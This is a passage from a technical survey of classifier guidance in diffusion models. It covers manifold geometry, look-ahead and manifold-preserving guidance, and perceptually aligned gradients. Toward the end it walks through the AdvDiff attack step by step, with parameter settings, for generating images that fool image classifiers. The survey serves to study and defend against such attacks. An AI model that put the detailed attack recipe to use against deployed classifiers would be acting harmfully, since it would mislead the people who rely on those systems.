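Setting $s = 1$ gives the direction along the line, and $s = 0$ gives the direction off it. As $h$ falls from 0.25 to 0.01, 77% of an offset remains with $s = 0.5$, but only 28% remains with $s = 0.1$. The sampler therefore keeps changes that are common in natural images and shrinks rare ones, even if the rare ones are technically on the manifold.

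All of this assumes Gaussian data. When the data isn't Gaussian, an offset along it can also grow. In the two-image example from the first section, where the only images are $-1$ and $+1$, a small push near zero can decide which image the sampler produces.

### Taking the gradient through the clean estimate

So far the push could point anywhere. An attacker gets its direction from a classifier, and there are two ways to do it. The naive way evaluates the classifier's gradient and adds it to the noisy state as it is. The other way feeds the clean estimate to the classifier and asks how the classifier's loss would change if the noisy state changed. This is look-ahead guidance, and it brings in an extra factor through the chain rule:

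$$\nabla_x L(\hat x_0(x)) = J^\top\, \nabla L(\hat x_0), \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x}.$$

For data on the line, $\hat x_0 = (\alpha x_1, 0)$, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha, 0)$. If the classifier's gradient is $(3, 4)$, the naive push is also $(3, 4)$, and most of it points off the line. The look-ahead push is $(3\alpha, 0)$, which has no component off the line. Moving the state off the line doesn't change the clean estimate, so it can't change the loss. The factor $\alpha$ also weakens the push early in sampling, when the current state carries little information about the finished image.

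Guo and colleagues extend this from a line to any flat subspace. They assume that an image with $D$ pixels is $X = AU$, where $A$ is a $D \times d$ matrix with orthonormal columns, $d$ is much smaller than $D$, and $U$ can have any distribution with a density. The score then splits into two parts at right angles:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = A\,\nabla \log p_t^{U}(A^\top x) \;-\; \frac{1}{h}\,(I - AA^\top)\,x ,$$

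where $p_t^{U}$ is the density of the noised $U$. The second part is the $-x_2/h$ of the line example. It is the same whatever the images in the subspace look like, so the factor $\sqrt{h'/h}$ for normal offsets holds for every distribution of this kind. Only the behaviour along the subspace depends on the data.

Their theorem on look-ahead guidance follows from this split. When the score goes into Tweedie's formula, the normal parts cancel, and what remains is a clean estimate that depends on the state only through $A^\top x$. Its Jacobian therefore sends every vector into the subspace. Guo and colleagues define the guidance as

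$$G(x_t, t) = -\beta(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\bigl(y - g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of some reward, $y$ a target value for it and $\beta$ a strength, and prove that $G$ stays in the subspace for any $g$. The argument uses nothing about the squared loss except the chain rule, so it covers a classifier's loss too.

They also state that naive guidance fails. According to their Proposition 1, if guidance adds a reward gradient $g$ perpendicular to the subspace with a strength of at least $b_0$, the average finished sample is off the subspace by more than $e^{-5/2} b_0 \approx 0.08\, b_0$ times $g$. This conflicts with the line example, where the offset goes to zero as the noise does. The conflict comes from the noise schedule, because the proof uses $h = 1 - \exp(-\sqrt{t})$ with a reverse equation whose speed is right only for $h = 1 - \exp(-t)$. If the speeds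 match, the pull toward the subspace grows fast enough near the end to cancel any push of bounded strength.

The warning still holds in practice despite this objection, because a real sampler takes a limited number of steps with an imperfect score, and nothing corrects a push added after the last step. A simulation by Guo and colleagues supports the warning. They drew 65,536 points from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space and trained a network with 14.8 million parameters on them. Without guidance, the part of a sample outside the subspace was on average 0.039 times as long as the part inside. They then chose a reward whose gradient had a part outside the subspace nine times as long as the part inside. Naive guidance took samples much further off the subspace than look-ahead guidance did, even though it was set to raise the reward by less per round (0.2 against 0.9).

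A second simulation used points from a 64-dimensional unit ball. Because 96% of such a ball's volume is within 5% of its surface, the data form a thin curved shell. At equal reward, look-ahead guidance again stayed closer to the data.

### What the training data cost the attacker

A sample can stay in the subspace and still be very unlikely under the data distribution. For example, the point $(10, 0)$ is on the line, but a standard normal number almost never reaches 10. Guidance along the manifold therefore needs a limit, which the pretrained score provides in Guo and colleagues' analysis.

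They study a loop. Each round generates a batch of samples, evaluates the reward's gradient at their average, builds look-ahead guidance from that gradient and runs the sampler again. They assume that the reward $f$ is concave and smooth and that the score is a linear function, which amounts to treating the data as Gaussian. The average output then approaches the solution of

$$\max_{x \,\in\, \mathrm{Span}(A)} \; f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x - \bar\mu)^\top\, \bar\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \bar\mu),$$

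where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. The second term is a penalty for leaving the average training image, and it is steepest in directions in which the training images vary least. If the reward has slope 3 in some direction and $\lambda = 2$, the best displacement is $1.5$ times the variance of the data in that direction. With variance 1 the sample moves by 1.5, and with variance 0.01 it moves by 0.015.

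The weight $\lambda$ cannot be arbitrarily small, because the theorem requires it to exceed $L$, a constant that measures how sharply the reward curves. Guidance alone therefore falls short of the highest reward, as it did in the simulations. Guo and colleagues reached the maximum only when they also retrained the score network on its own guided samples, which moved the samples further off the subspace.

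Neither assumption holds in an attack, because a classifier's loss is not concave and an image generator's score is far from linear. The optimisation result is therefore best read as a description of the trade-off, in which the generator penalises each change according to how unusual it is in the training data. The penalty is small if the classifier is sensitive to a feature that already varies among natural images.

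In their experiment with real images, Guo and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion v1.5 with an artificial reward, an ImageNet classifier (ResNet-18) whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. The reward rose and levelled off, at a higher value for stronger guidance. Meanwhile, the pictures changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds into abstract, stylised images, a change that someone who had asked for a photograph would notice. They didn't measure the distance from any manifold, so the result doesn't show whether the guidance pushed the images off the manifold or moved them along it to a part that contains drawings.

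### Curved manifolds

Natural images do not form a flat subspace. A flat subspace contains the average of any two of its points, but the average of two photographs of dogs is usually not a photograph of a dog.

The simpler of curvature's two effects is that a large push along the tangent leaves the manifold by disproportionately more than a small one. A step of length $a$ along the tangent of a unit circle ends about $a^2/2$ outside the circle, so a step of 0.1 misses by 0.005 and a step of 1 misses by 0.41. A hundred steps of 0.01 miss by only 0.005 in total, even if nothing corrects them. This is a reason to spread an attack over many small pushes. *Harpoon* (2026), which guides diffusion models for tabular data, relies on the same idea when it assumes that the manifold looks flat from close enough.

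The other effect is that look-ahead guidance stops being tangential. Its Jacobian has a general form that holds for any data:

$$J = \frac{\alpha}{h}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t).$$

The covariance describes how the clean images compatible with the current state vary, and the gradient can only point in directions in which they vary. If the images lie on a line, they vary only along it, but if they lie on a circle and the noise is high, they are spread around the whole circle and vary in both dimensions.

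Suppose the data is spread evenly on a unit circle and a state is at distance $\alpha$ from the centre, where it would be without noise. At $h = 0.9$, the clean estimate responds almost as much to a push off the circle as to one along it. At $h = 0.25$ it responds 27% as much, and at $h = 0.01$ only 0.5% as much. So the normal part of the gradient is large early, while later steps can still remove it, and has nearly disappeared by the time they can't. If the score is accurate, look-ahead guidance is therefore safer on a curved manifold than the flat theorem alone would suggest.

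The clean estimate, which is the image the classifier receives, also moves off the manifold. At $h = 0.25$ it is 0.81 from the centre, well inside the circle.

### Inexact scores and accumulated errors

A network learns the score from noised training images, so its estimate is accurate where such images are common. A large push can move the state to a region where the network had few or no training examples, and its estimate of the restoring term $-x_\perp/h$ is unreliable there. The next step then starts from a state that contains the resulting error.

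*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) traces how such errors grow, starting with what the network predicts. Diffusion models may predict the noise, the clean image, or the velocity, which is the difference between the noise and the image. A model that predicts noise has to convert its prediction into a clean estimate, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{h}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha$, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies its errors. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, $\alpha$ starts at about 0.006, so the first step magnifies them more than 150 times. A model that predicts the clean image directly doesn't need this division.

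For a perfect network, noise is easier to predict at high noise levels, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the magnification. But Lee and Lee cite evidence that real networks keep a residual error at those levels. They prove that, given this residual error, the accumulated error of noise prediction has no upper limit as sampling starts from ever purer noise, while that of clean-image prediction stays bounded.

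They tested this on two crossed lines placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions, with networks that differed only in what they predicted. They used look-ahead guidance at a strength of 10 over 100 steps. They counted a sample as on the manifold if its distance to a line was within the range that contains 95% of the true data. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples met this threshold with clean-image prediction, 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction.

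Look-ahead guidance with an exact score would have stayed close to the lines, so the learned score is responsible for the 0.5%. Part of the failure may come from the size of the networks, which predicted noise in 512 dimensions with hidden layers 256 units wide. But noise prediction had already collapsed in 32 dimensions, where width was not a constraint.

The gap is smaller with real generators. Lee and Lee steered ImageNet models toward 143 bird species and judged the results with a different classifier. At an equal accuracy of about 26.6%, FID against photographs of those species was 32.9 for a clean-image model, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for a noise model. Under stronger guidance the noise model's accuracy rose to 29.6%, but its images repeated the same few poses against dark backgrounds. The models also differed in architecture and in whether they worked on latents or pixels,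 so the prediction target may not explain the whole difference.

These results seem to contradict the table above. Lee and Lee hold that early steps do the most damage, because the pull toward the manifold is weakest there, and that samples which leave the manifold early can't return. In the line example, early pushes off the line do the least damage. In both cases the pull is weak at high noise, since its strength is proportional to $1/h$. With an exact score, the weak early pull doesn't matter, because the stronger pull later brings the state back to the manifold. With a learned score, the state may have reached a region where the later pull is wrong. Early steps also settle the overall layout of a picture, and later correction can't restore a layout that has changed.

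For an attacker, this favours early pushes that are small enough to keep the state where the network is reliable. Late pushes carry a separate risk, because near the end of sampling the probability is so concentrated around the manifold that even a small component normal to it makes an image much less likely (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *ManifoldGD*). *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) weakens guidance toward the end for a related reason, which is that one of the distorting effects of guidance provably grows without limit there.

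### Guiding the clean estimate itself

Look-ahead guidance is slow, because it has to differentiate through the diffusion network at every step. In Guo and colleagues' image experiment, it raised the time per round from 4.9 to 15.8 seconds. He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, proposed a shortcut known as MPGD. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ as usual.
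2. Move it down the gradient of the loss, $\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 - c\,\nabla_{\hat x_0} L(\hat x_0)$.
3. Add the predicted noise back at the next level, as DDIM does.

The gradient stops at the clean estimate instead of passing through the diffusion network, which saves time but drops the factor $J$ that kept the push on the line. With a classifier gradient of $(3, 4)$, the clean estimate moves from $(\alpha x_1, 0)$ to $(\alpha x_1 - 3c,\, -4c)$, which is off the line. He et al. prove that the next state has the right distance from the manifold, but only if the gradient is already tangent to it. They also assume a flat manifold and a network that recovers the noise exactly. No network can recover the noise along the line exactly, because it would have to determine both $U$ and $\varepsilon_1$ from the single number $x_1$. Their conclusion still holds, because the distance from the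 line depends only on $\varepsilon_2$, which an exact score does recover.

He et al. make the gradient tangent by using an autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. The decoder's output should look like a natural image. One version, MPGD-AE, replaces the loss $L(\hat x_0)$ with $L(D(E(\hat x_0)))$ before taking the gradient. On the line, with $E(x) = x_1$ and $D(z) = (z, 0)$, the loss no longer depends on $x_2$ and the gradient becomes $(3, 0)$. Another version, MPGD-Z, encodes the clean estimate, takes the gradient step on the code and decodes the result.

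A perfect autoencoder, one that reproduces every natural image without error, yields tangent gradients if its encoder also ignores changes at right angles to the manifold. He and colleagues state that perfect reconstruction is enough, but the encoder $E(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with the same decoder reproduces every point of the line and has the gradient $(3, 3)$, which is not tangent to it. Real encoders are neural networks and may also respond to changes at right angles to the manifold, as classifiers do. MPGD-Z is less exposed to this problem because its result comes out of the decoder.

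In their main test with pixels, they generated 1,000 faces, each meant to resemble a reference photograph. They measured image quality with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a metric related to FID, and resemblance with a face-recognition network. Lower is better in every column. FreeDoM is an earlier method that takes its gradient through the clean estimate.

| Method | KID | Distance from reference face | Seconds per image |
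|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.4 |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.7 |
| MPGD without autoencoder | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.8 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.8 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.9 |

MPGD-Z brings the quality score back almost to its unguided value but weakens the resemblance, while MPGD-AE improves the score only slightly. The clear advantage over FreeDoM is speed. Lee and Lee object that He and colleagues used the same face-recognition network to guide the images and to judge them, which would reward images that merely fool it. They add that the paper has "manifold preserving" in its title but reports no measure designed to detect departures from the manifold.

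He and colleagues ran one indirect check. They measured how closely the guidance gradient lined up with the score, which they reasoned points toward the manifold. Guidance through the clean estimate deviated most at the beginning of sampling, as the circle example predicts. MPGD without an autoencoder deviated moderately at the end, where errors are hardest to undo, and the autoencoder almost eliminated this deviation. Roy and colleagues also work with an autoencoder's latents, but they estimate the tangent directions from the nearest neighbours of the current state. They warn that strict projection can over-smooth the result. Others split the push relative to the score. In *TAG*, Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2026) instead split the sampler's own step relative to the current state, whose direction is not normal to the data manifold.

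Latent diffusion models include an autoencoder, so MPGD can take its gradient step directly on the latent. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) uses this version and claims that the autoencoder ensures a gradient tangent to the manifold. This claim is too strong, because the latent of a 256-pixel ImageNet picture typically has 4,096 numbers, while Lee and Lee cite estimates of only 26 to 43 dimensions for the manifold of ImageNet images. Most directions in latent space therefore lead away from natural images, and the decoder will still turn a latent that has moved in one of those directions into pixels.

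A push that keeps the image plausible can still change what it shows. He et al. guided Stable Diffusion toward the style of a reference painting while a caption specified the content. The style distance fell from 761 to 441, but the score for how well the image matched its caption also fell, from 31.6 to 26.6. Some loss of content was acceptable in that task, but an attacker needs to change the classifier's answer while keeping the content the same.

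## Why a classifier's gradient can fool the classifier without changing what the image shows

Guiding a sampler toward "goldfinch" with a classifier's gradient may produce a picture of a goldfinch, or a picture of something else that the classifier labels a goldfinch. The update formula is the same in both cases. The outcome depends largely on how the classifier responds to changes that never occur in natural images.

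In the line example, every natural image has the form $(U, 0)$. Suppose the image shows a goldfinch if $U > 0$, and the classifier labels it a goldfinch if the score $x_1 + k x_2$ is positive. Since $x_2$ is zero in every natural image, the classifier labels them all correctly whatever $k$ is, and training on them cannot determine $k$. From the image $(-1, 0)$, moving along the line changes the label only after a distance of 1, at the true border between the classes. If $k = 0$, the gradient points along the line, so following it also changes the label only at the border. If $k = 10$, the gradient points in the direction $(1, 10)$, and following it changes the label after a distance of about 0.1, when the image has moved only about 1% of the way to the border along the line.

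Anders and co-workers proved a general version of this in 2020. A function can be zero everywhere on a smooth manifold and still have almost any gradient at right angles to it. Adding such a function to a classifier's score can change its gradient without changing any of its answers on natural images. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates this result but cautions that trained networks don't have arbitrary gradients off the manifold, because their architecture and training constrain them. The size of $k$ in practice therefore has to be measured.

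### Low loss without the class

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, steered ImageNet diffusion models by look-ahead guidance with a ResNet-50 trained only on clean images. In one test the target was "indigo bird", and they measured the classifier's loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds for reference. During sampling, the loss on the generated images oscillated early and then fell quickly. It reached a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

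Guidance provably lowers the loss late in sampling under certain smoothness conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the image. With an exact score and a flat manifold, look-ahead guidance would have removed every part of the gradient that pointed off the manifold. A failure like this one therefore requires an inexact score, a curved manifold, or a change along the manifold that misleads the classifier.

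Overconfidence can make the problem worse. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the target class. At $p = 0.99$, the gradient is only 1% of the score's gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes how a classifier that becomes certain too early leaves the remaining steps almost unguided. If a faint pattern makes the classifier certain, the sampler gets little further guidance toward drawing the bird. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) links better guidance to classifiers that are smooth and calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right.

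### What training on noise changes

Dhariwal and Nichol's original method used a classifier trained on noisy images. Shen and colleagues argue that noise makes a classifier smoother. Let $\ell$ be a loss whose size never exceeds $C$, and average it over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x + \sigma\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The averaged loss $\hat\ell$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, which limits how much it can change per unit of distance. The bound follows from writing the gradient as $\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]/\sigma$. In any one direction, this is at most $C/\sigma$ times the average size of a standard normal number, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. Even if the original loss jumps abruptly, the averaged loss can't be steeper than $1.6C$ at $\sigma = 0.5$. This protection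 weakens as sampling approaches a clean image, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ the limit is $80C$.

The bound doesn't rule out invisible attacks. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it allows the averaged loss to change by $C/2$ over a distance of 0.31, which is about a tenth of a brightness level per value when spread over the 196,608 colour values of a 256 × 256 image. The bound also assumes that the loss has an upper limit $C$, which the usual classification loss lacks, and it applies to an average of the ordinary classifier's loss, whereas a noise-trained classifier is a separate network.

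The line example shows more directly why noise training helps. Noise makes $x_2$ vary independently of the class. With $k = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the term $kx_2$ adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 to a score whose useful part has a standard deviation of about 1. Training on noisy images therefore pushes $k$ toward zero. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of a perfect noise-trained classifier is the score function of noisy images of the class minus the score function of all noisy images. If all classes lie in one flat subspace, both score functions contain the same restoring term $-x_\perp/h$, which cancels, so the classifier's gradient has no off-manifold part.

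Ordinary classifiers handle noise badly. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one network on clean images and another on noisy ones to recognise women's faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance before step 100 of the 400 noising steps, where the noise variance $h$ is only about 0.23. Giving it the estimate of the clean image restored high accuracy, but its gradients still changed more from step to step than those of the noise-trained network. The researchers steadied the gradient with a running average that keeps 99% of its previous value at each step.

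With this average, an ordinary classifier could guide well. On a synthetic dataset of sports balls, the share of images labelled "baseball" rose from 30% to 91%, and FID against real baseballs fell from 155 to 18.5, so the sampler was evidently drawing baseballs. The result on larger face images is harder to interpret. More than 99% of the finished images were labelled "female", but Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered. The same classifier guided and labelled the images, so the 99% could reflect changed faces or a fooled classifier. FID against women's faces improved by 7.5 points, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

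### Gradients that look like the class

Shen and colleagues compared classifiers' gradients without a diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch". The resulting images resembled the birds when the gradients came from a noise-trained classifier or an adversarially robust one, which is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Gradients from an ordinary ResNet-50 produced unrecognisable images.

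Gradients that resemble the class are called perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect them to robustness off the manifold. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of a classifier's squared response equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. On the line, this share is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, or 99% for $k = 10$ and 1% for $k = 0.1$. They also argue that robust training lowers this share because it penalises sensitivity in every direction, while a classifier needs sensitivity only along the manifold to tell classes apart. Training can therefore reduce $k$ without losing accuracy.

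Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder and used LPIPS to compare each classifier's gradient with a diffusion model's score. Ordinary networks responded more to random noise off the manifold than along it. As robust training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell while the response along the manifold stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble the score. With even stronger training, the response along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped sharply and the gradients resembled the score less.

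To make guidance draw the target class, Shen and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. At each step, they apply random changes to the clean estimate, such as shifts, resizing, colour adjustments and cut-out patches, and average the gradients. Shifting the image should greatly weaken patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but not features such as a yellow body and black wings. With ten random changes, the target's colour and shape appeared in the ResNet-50's accumulated gradients.

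They tested this averaging together with an adaptive step size. On faces guided by sketches, FID improved from 52.2 with FreeDoM, the method they built on, to 41.3. On ImageNet images guided by captions, the score for matching the caption rose from 25.9 to 27.7. That score was computed with a larger network than the one used for guidance, which reduces the risk of rewarding images that merely fool the guidance network. Shen and colleagues concede that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

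An attacker benefits when the classifier's gradient looks like noise. Suppose the attacker asks the diffusion model for a mushroom and adds a classifier's gradient toward "dog", as AdvDiff does in a targeted attack. If the gradient resembles a dog, strong guidance may draw a dog, so the label changes along with the image. If it resembles noise, the label can change while the image still shows a mushroom. A robust classifier is therefore harder to attack, because changing its answer takes a larger push and that push is more likely to make the image show the target class. But the sampler tends to erase noise-like pushes, so the attacker needs one that survives denoising and still looks meaningless to a person.

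### When the class is supposed to change

Visual counterfactual explanations use the same method for the opposite purpose. They show what would have to change in a photograph for a classifier to give a different answer, such as longer fur for a cat to be classified as a Persian. The change has to be visible to explain anything to a viewer.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to a photograph for the first half of a 200-step process, then denoise it with one guidance term that raises the probability of the new class and another that keeps the picture close to the original. With an ordinary classifier, this produced very small changes that they compare to adversarial examples. In one case the classifier labelled a ladybird a weevil with 99% confidence, although the picture had hardly changed. Giving the classifier the clean estimate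 was again not enough to prevent this.

Their solution borrows the gradient of a robust classifier. They keep that gradient if it lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient $v$, and otherwise project it onto the edge of the cone around $v$. The resulting direction is

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to $v$. On the edge of the cone, three quarters of the squared length still come from the ordinary classifier, yet the finished images show the new class. One plausible reason is that the robust part keeps pointing in a similar direction from step to step and accumulates, while the ordinary part partly cancels itself out.

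Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that borrowing a robust model's gradient may hide what the target classifier contributes to the explanation. They use only the target's gradient and set it to zero outside the image region that matters most for the original label. However, their generator also receives a text prompt naming the new class, so the prompt may cause the visible change. An attacker would avoid the robust model's gradient and either omit the prompt or use it to preserve the original class.

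Later work has mostly made these explanations faster and more localised. DiME, an early method, denoises a whole image at each guidance step and needs about 1,800 steps per explanation, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). FastDiME replaces this denoising with the one-step clean estimate. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that *MaskDiME*, which changes only the regions that matter for the decision, is more than 30 times faster than their baseline. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is about three times faster again. It keeps the image at one noise level, predicts a clean version in a single pass and stops once the target probability reaches a threshold. This rule limits unnecessary edits, but it would work equally well for an attacker, because it is met as soon as the classifier's prediction changes.

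In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested how often supposed explanations are adversarial examples. They trained a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the classifier, and counted how many of the image changes that flipped the classifier's answer also flipped the second network's. The table compares DiME and FastDiME with ACE, which filters an ordinary attack's gradient through a diffusion model, and with their own method, SCE, which also uses a diffusion model but takes its gradient from a smoothed imitation of the classifier.

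| Attribute changed in face photographs | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 91% | 78% | 98% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 64% | 52% | 80% | 98% |
| Smile, with a misleading copyright tag in the training data | 12% | 15% | 56% | 100% |

For blond hair, almost half of FastDiME's successes worked only on the original network. These methods were designed to produce meaningful changes, and an attacker has no reason to be as careful. The test may favour SCE, which relies on an imitation of the classifier. The test also doesn't involve human viewers, so a change that transfers to another network may still be invisible to people.

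### The dispute over adversarial images on the manifold

Bender and colleagues hold that a classifier also responds spuriously to changes along the image manifold, so staying on the manifold doesn't prevent adversarial examples. Others attribute adversarial examples mainly to directions off the manifold. The disagreement is easier to assess as two separate questions: whether adversarial examples exist on the manifold, and whether a gradient leads to them.

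On-manifold adversarial examples do exist. Stutz and colleagues define one as an image that the classifier gets wrong even though the original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. Misclassified natural photographs, such as the shark on sand, meet this definition. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested for such examples on artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. The data points lie on spheres, and their class depends only on their distance from the centre. The attack moves a point to raise the classifier's loss and restores its original distance from the centre after each step. The point therefore stays on the manifold and keeps its class, but the attack still found errors.

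On-manifold adversarial examples are harder to reach than off-manifold ones, even when a classifier has both. Suppose the classifier in the line example answers "goldfinch" only if $x_1 + 10x_2$ exceeds 0.1. It now misclassifies goldfinches with $U$ between 0 and 0.1, which are 4% of all images. An attacker starting from the goldfinch at $U = 1$ has to move 0.9 along the line to reach this region, but can also change the classifier's answer by moving only 0.09 at right angles to the line. An attack that looks for the shortest distance will therefore find the off-manifold example.

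Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training produces this geometry by first moving the decision boundary close to the image manifold and then forming shallow dimples around the training examples, which can stay shallow because the gradients at right angles to the manifold are steep. Using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold, the researchers split ordinary adversarial perturbations into two parts. The off-manifold part alone came close to changing the label. The part along the manifold was small and barely affected the classifier, but it looked meaningful. When an 8 was relabelled as a 2, for example, this part began to open the digit's loops. Attacks confined to the estimated manifold had to make much larger changes, which resembled the target class.

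This evidence suggests that strong pushes along the manifold tend to flip the label. Stutz and colleagues likewise found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones, but some of their examples kept the class, such as an 8 without its tail. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones, using approximations of the manifold. This need not contradict the longer distances, because distance and success rate are different measures. An approximate manifold may also include directions in which natural images don't vary.

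The approximation is a weakness on both sides. An autoencoder that compresses heavily loses fine texture, so Shamir and colleagues' method could count a natural change of texture as off-manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) therefore uses artificial images whose true labels can be computed, and notes that defences based on the off-manifold explanation have a poor record. By contrast, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that perturbations made with pixel gradients are mostly off-manifold. Its attack suppresses the off-manifold components with simple operations such as resizing, which are at best rough substitutes for projection onto a manifold.

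Most of these experiments attacked finished images or the latent codes of older generators, so they don't settle what happens during diffusion sampling. Bender and colleagues ran a more relevant test on artificial pictures that vary only in a square's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. When SCE's gradient passed through the diffusion model, 96% of the successful changes also worked on the imitation network. Without the diffusion model, only 41% did, which suggests that it had removed much of the off-manifold pattern. When they kept the diffusion model but used the original classifier instead of the smoothed one, only 2% of attempts changed the label. They attribute such failures to searches that get stuck on the classifier's uneven surface.

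The diffusion model is a less reliable filter on photographs, as the low rates for DiME and FastDiME indicate. Testing whether an attack transfers between networks can't fully identify why it succeeds. Wiles and colleagues found that ordinary errors often transfer, but adversarial noise often does too, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem for their account. A sampling attack on photographs probably succeeds through a mixture of off-manifold patterns that denoising fails to remove and natural-looking changes that the classifier handles badly.

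## Adding the attacker's gradient at every sampling step

The most direct way to attack a sampler is to let the diffusion model take its normal step, push the result slightly toward the wrong label, and repeat until the image is finished. AdvDiff (Dai et al.) works this way. Most later attacks of this kind differ from it in which image they give the classifier, how far they push, or which parts of the image they leave unchanged.

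### AdvDiff step by step

The attacker chooses the class $y$ that the picture should show, such as a mushroom, and the label $y_a$ that the classifier should give, such as a dog. After drawing the starting noise $x_T$, they repeat two operations at every step:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step toward $y$ with classifier-free guidance, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
2. Run the target classifier on $x_{t-1}$ and move the state along $v(x_{t-1})$, where $v(x) = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $y_a$:

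$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, v(x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise the sampler adds at that step, and $s$ is the guidance strength. The next step starts from $x^*_{t-1}$.

At the end, the attacker keeps the finished image $x_0$ if the classifier labels it $y_a$. They also use the gradient at the finished image to change the starting noise,

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\, v(x_0),$$

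and run the sampler again, for $N$ passes in total. The factor $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the noise variance at $x_T$, which is close to 1, and $a$ is another strength. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues set $s = 0.7$, $a = 0.5$ and $N = 5$. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, they set $s = 0.5$, $a = 1$ and $N = 10$.

In a deterministic sampler $\sigma_t$ is zero, so the per-step push would vanish. The ImageNet experiments use DDIM with 200 steps, and there the gradient goes into the predicted noise instead:

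$$\hat\epsilon_t = \tilde\epsilon_t - \sqrt{h_t}\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t).$$

The predicted noise is $-\sqrt{h_t}$ times the score, so this is the same as adding the classifier's gradient to the score. The ImageNet generator works on latents, but the classifiers take pixels, so an implementation has to decode each noisy latent before classifying it. The published pseudocode omits this step.

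### The derivation and its weak point

The per-step push comes from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants a next state that is plausible after $x_t$ and also likely to end up with the label $y_a$:

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) \;\propto\; p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is the sampler's own Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Dai and colleagues approximate the logarithm of the second factor by a straight line around $\mu$ with slope $g = v(\mu)$. Up to a constant, the log-density is then

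$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g .$$

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same variance, but with its mean shifted to $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$. To sample from it, the attacker takes the ordinary step and adds $\sigma_t^2 g$. This is Dhariwal and Nichol's argument with a wrong label in place of the right one. AdvDiff multiplies the added term by the strength $s$, which would be 1 if the attacker followed Bayes' rule exactly. It also computes the gradient at the newly drawn state instead of at $\mu$, which makes little difference when the steps are small.

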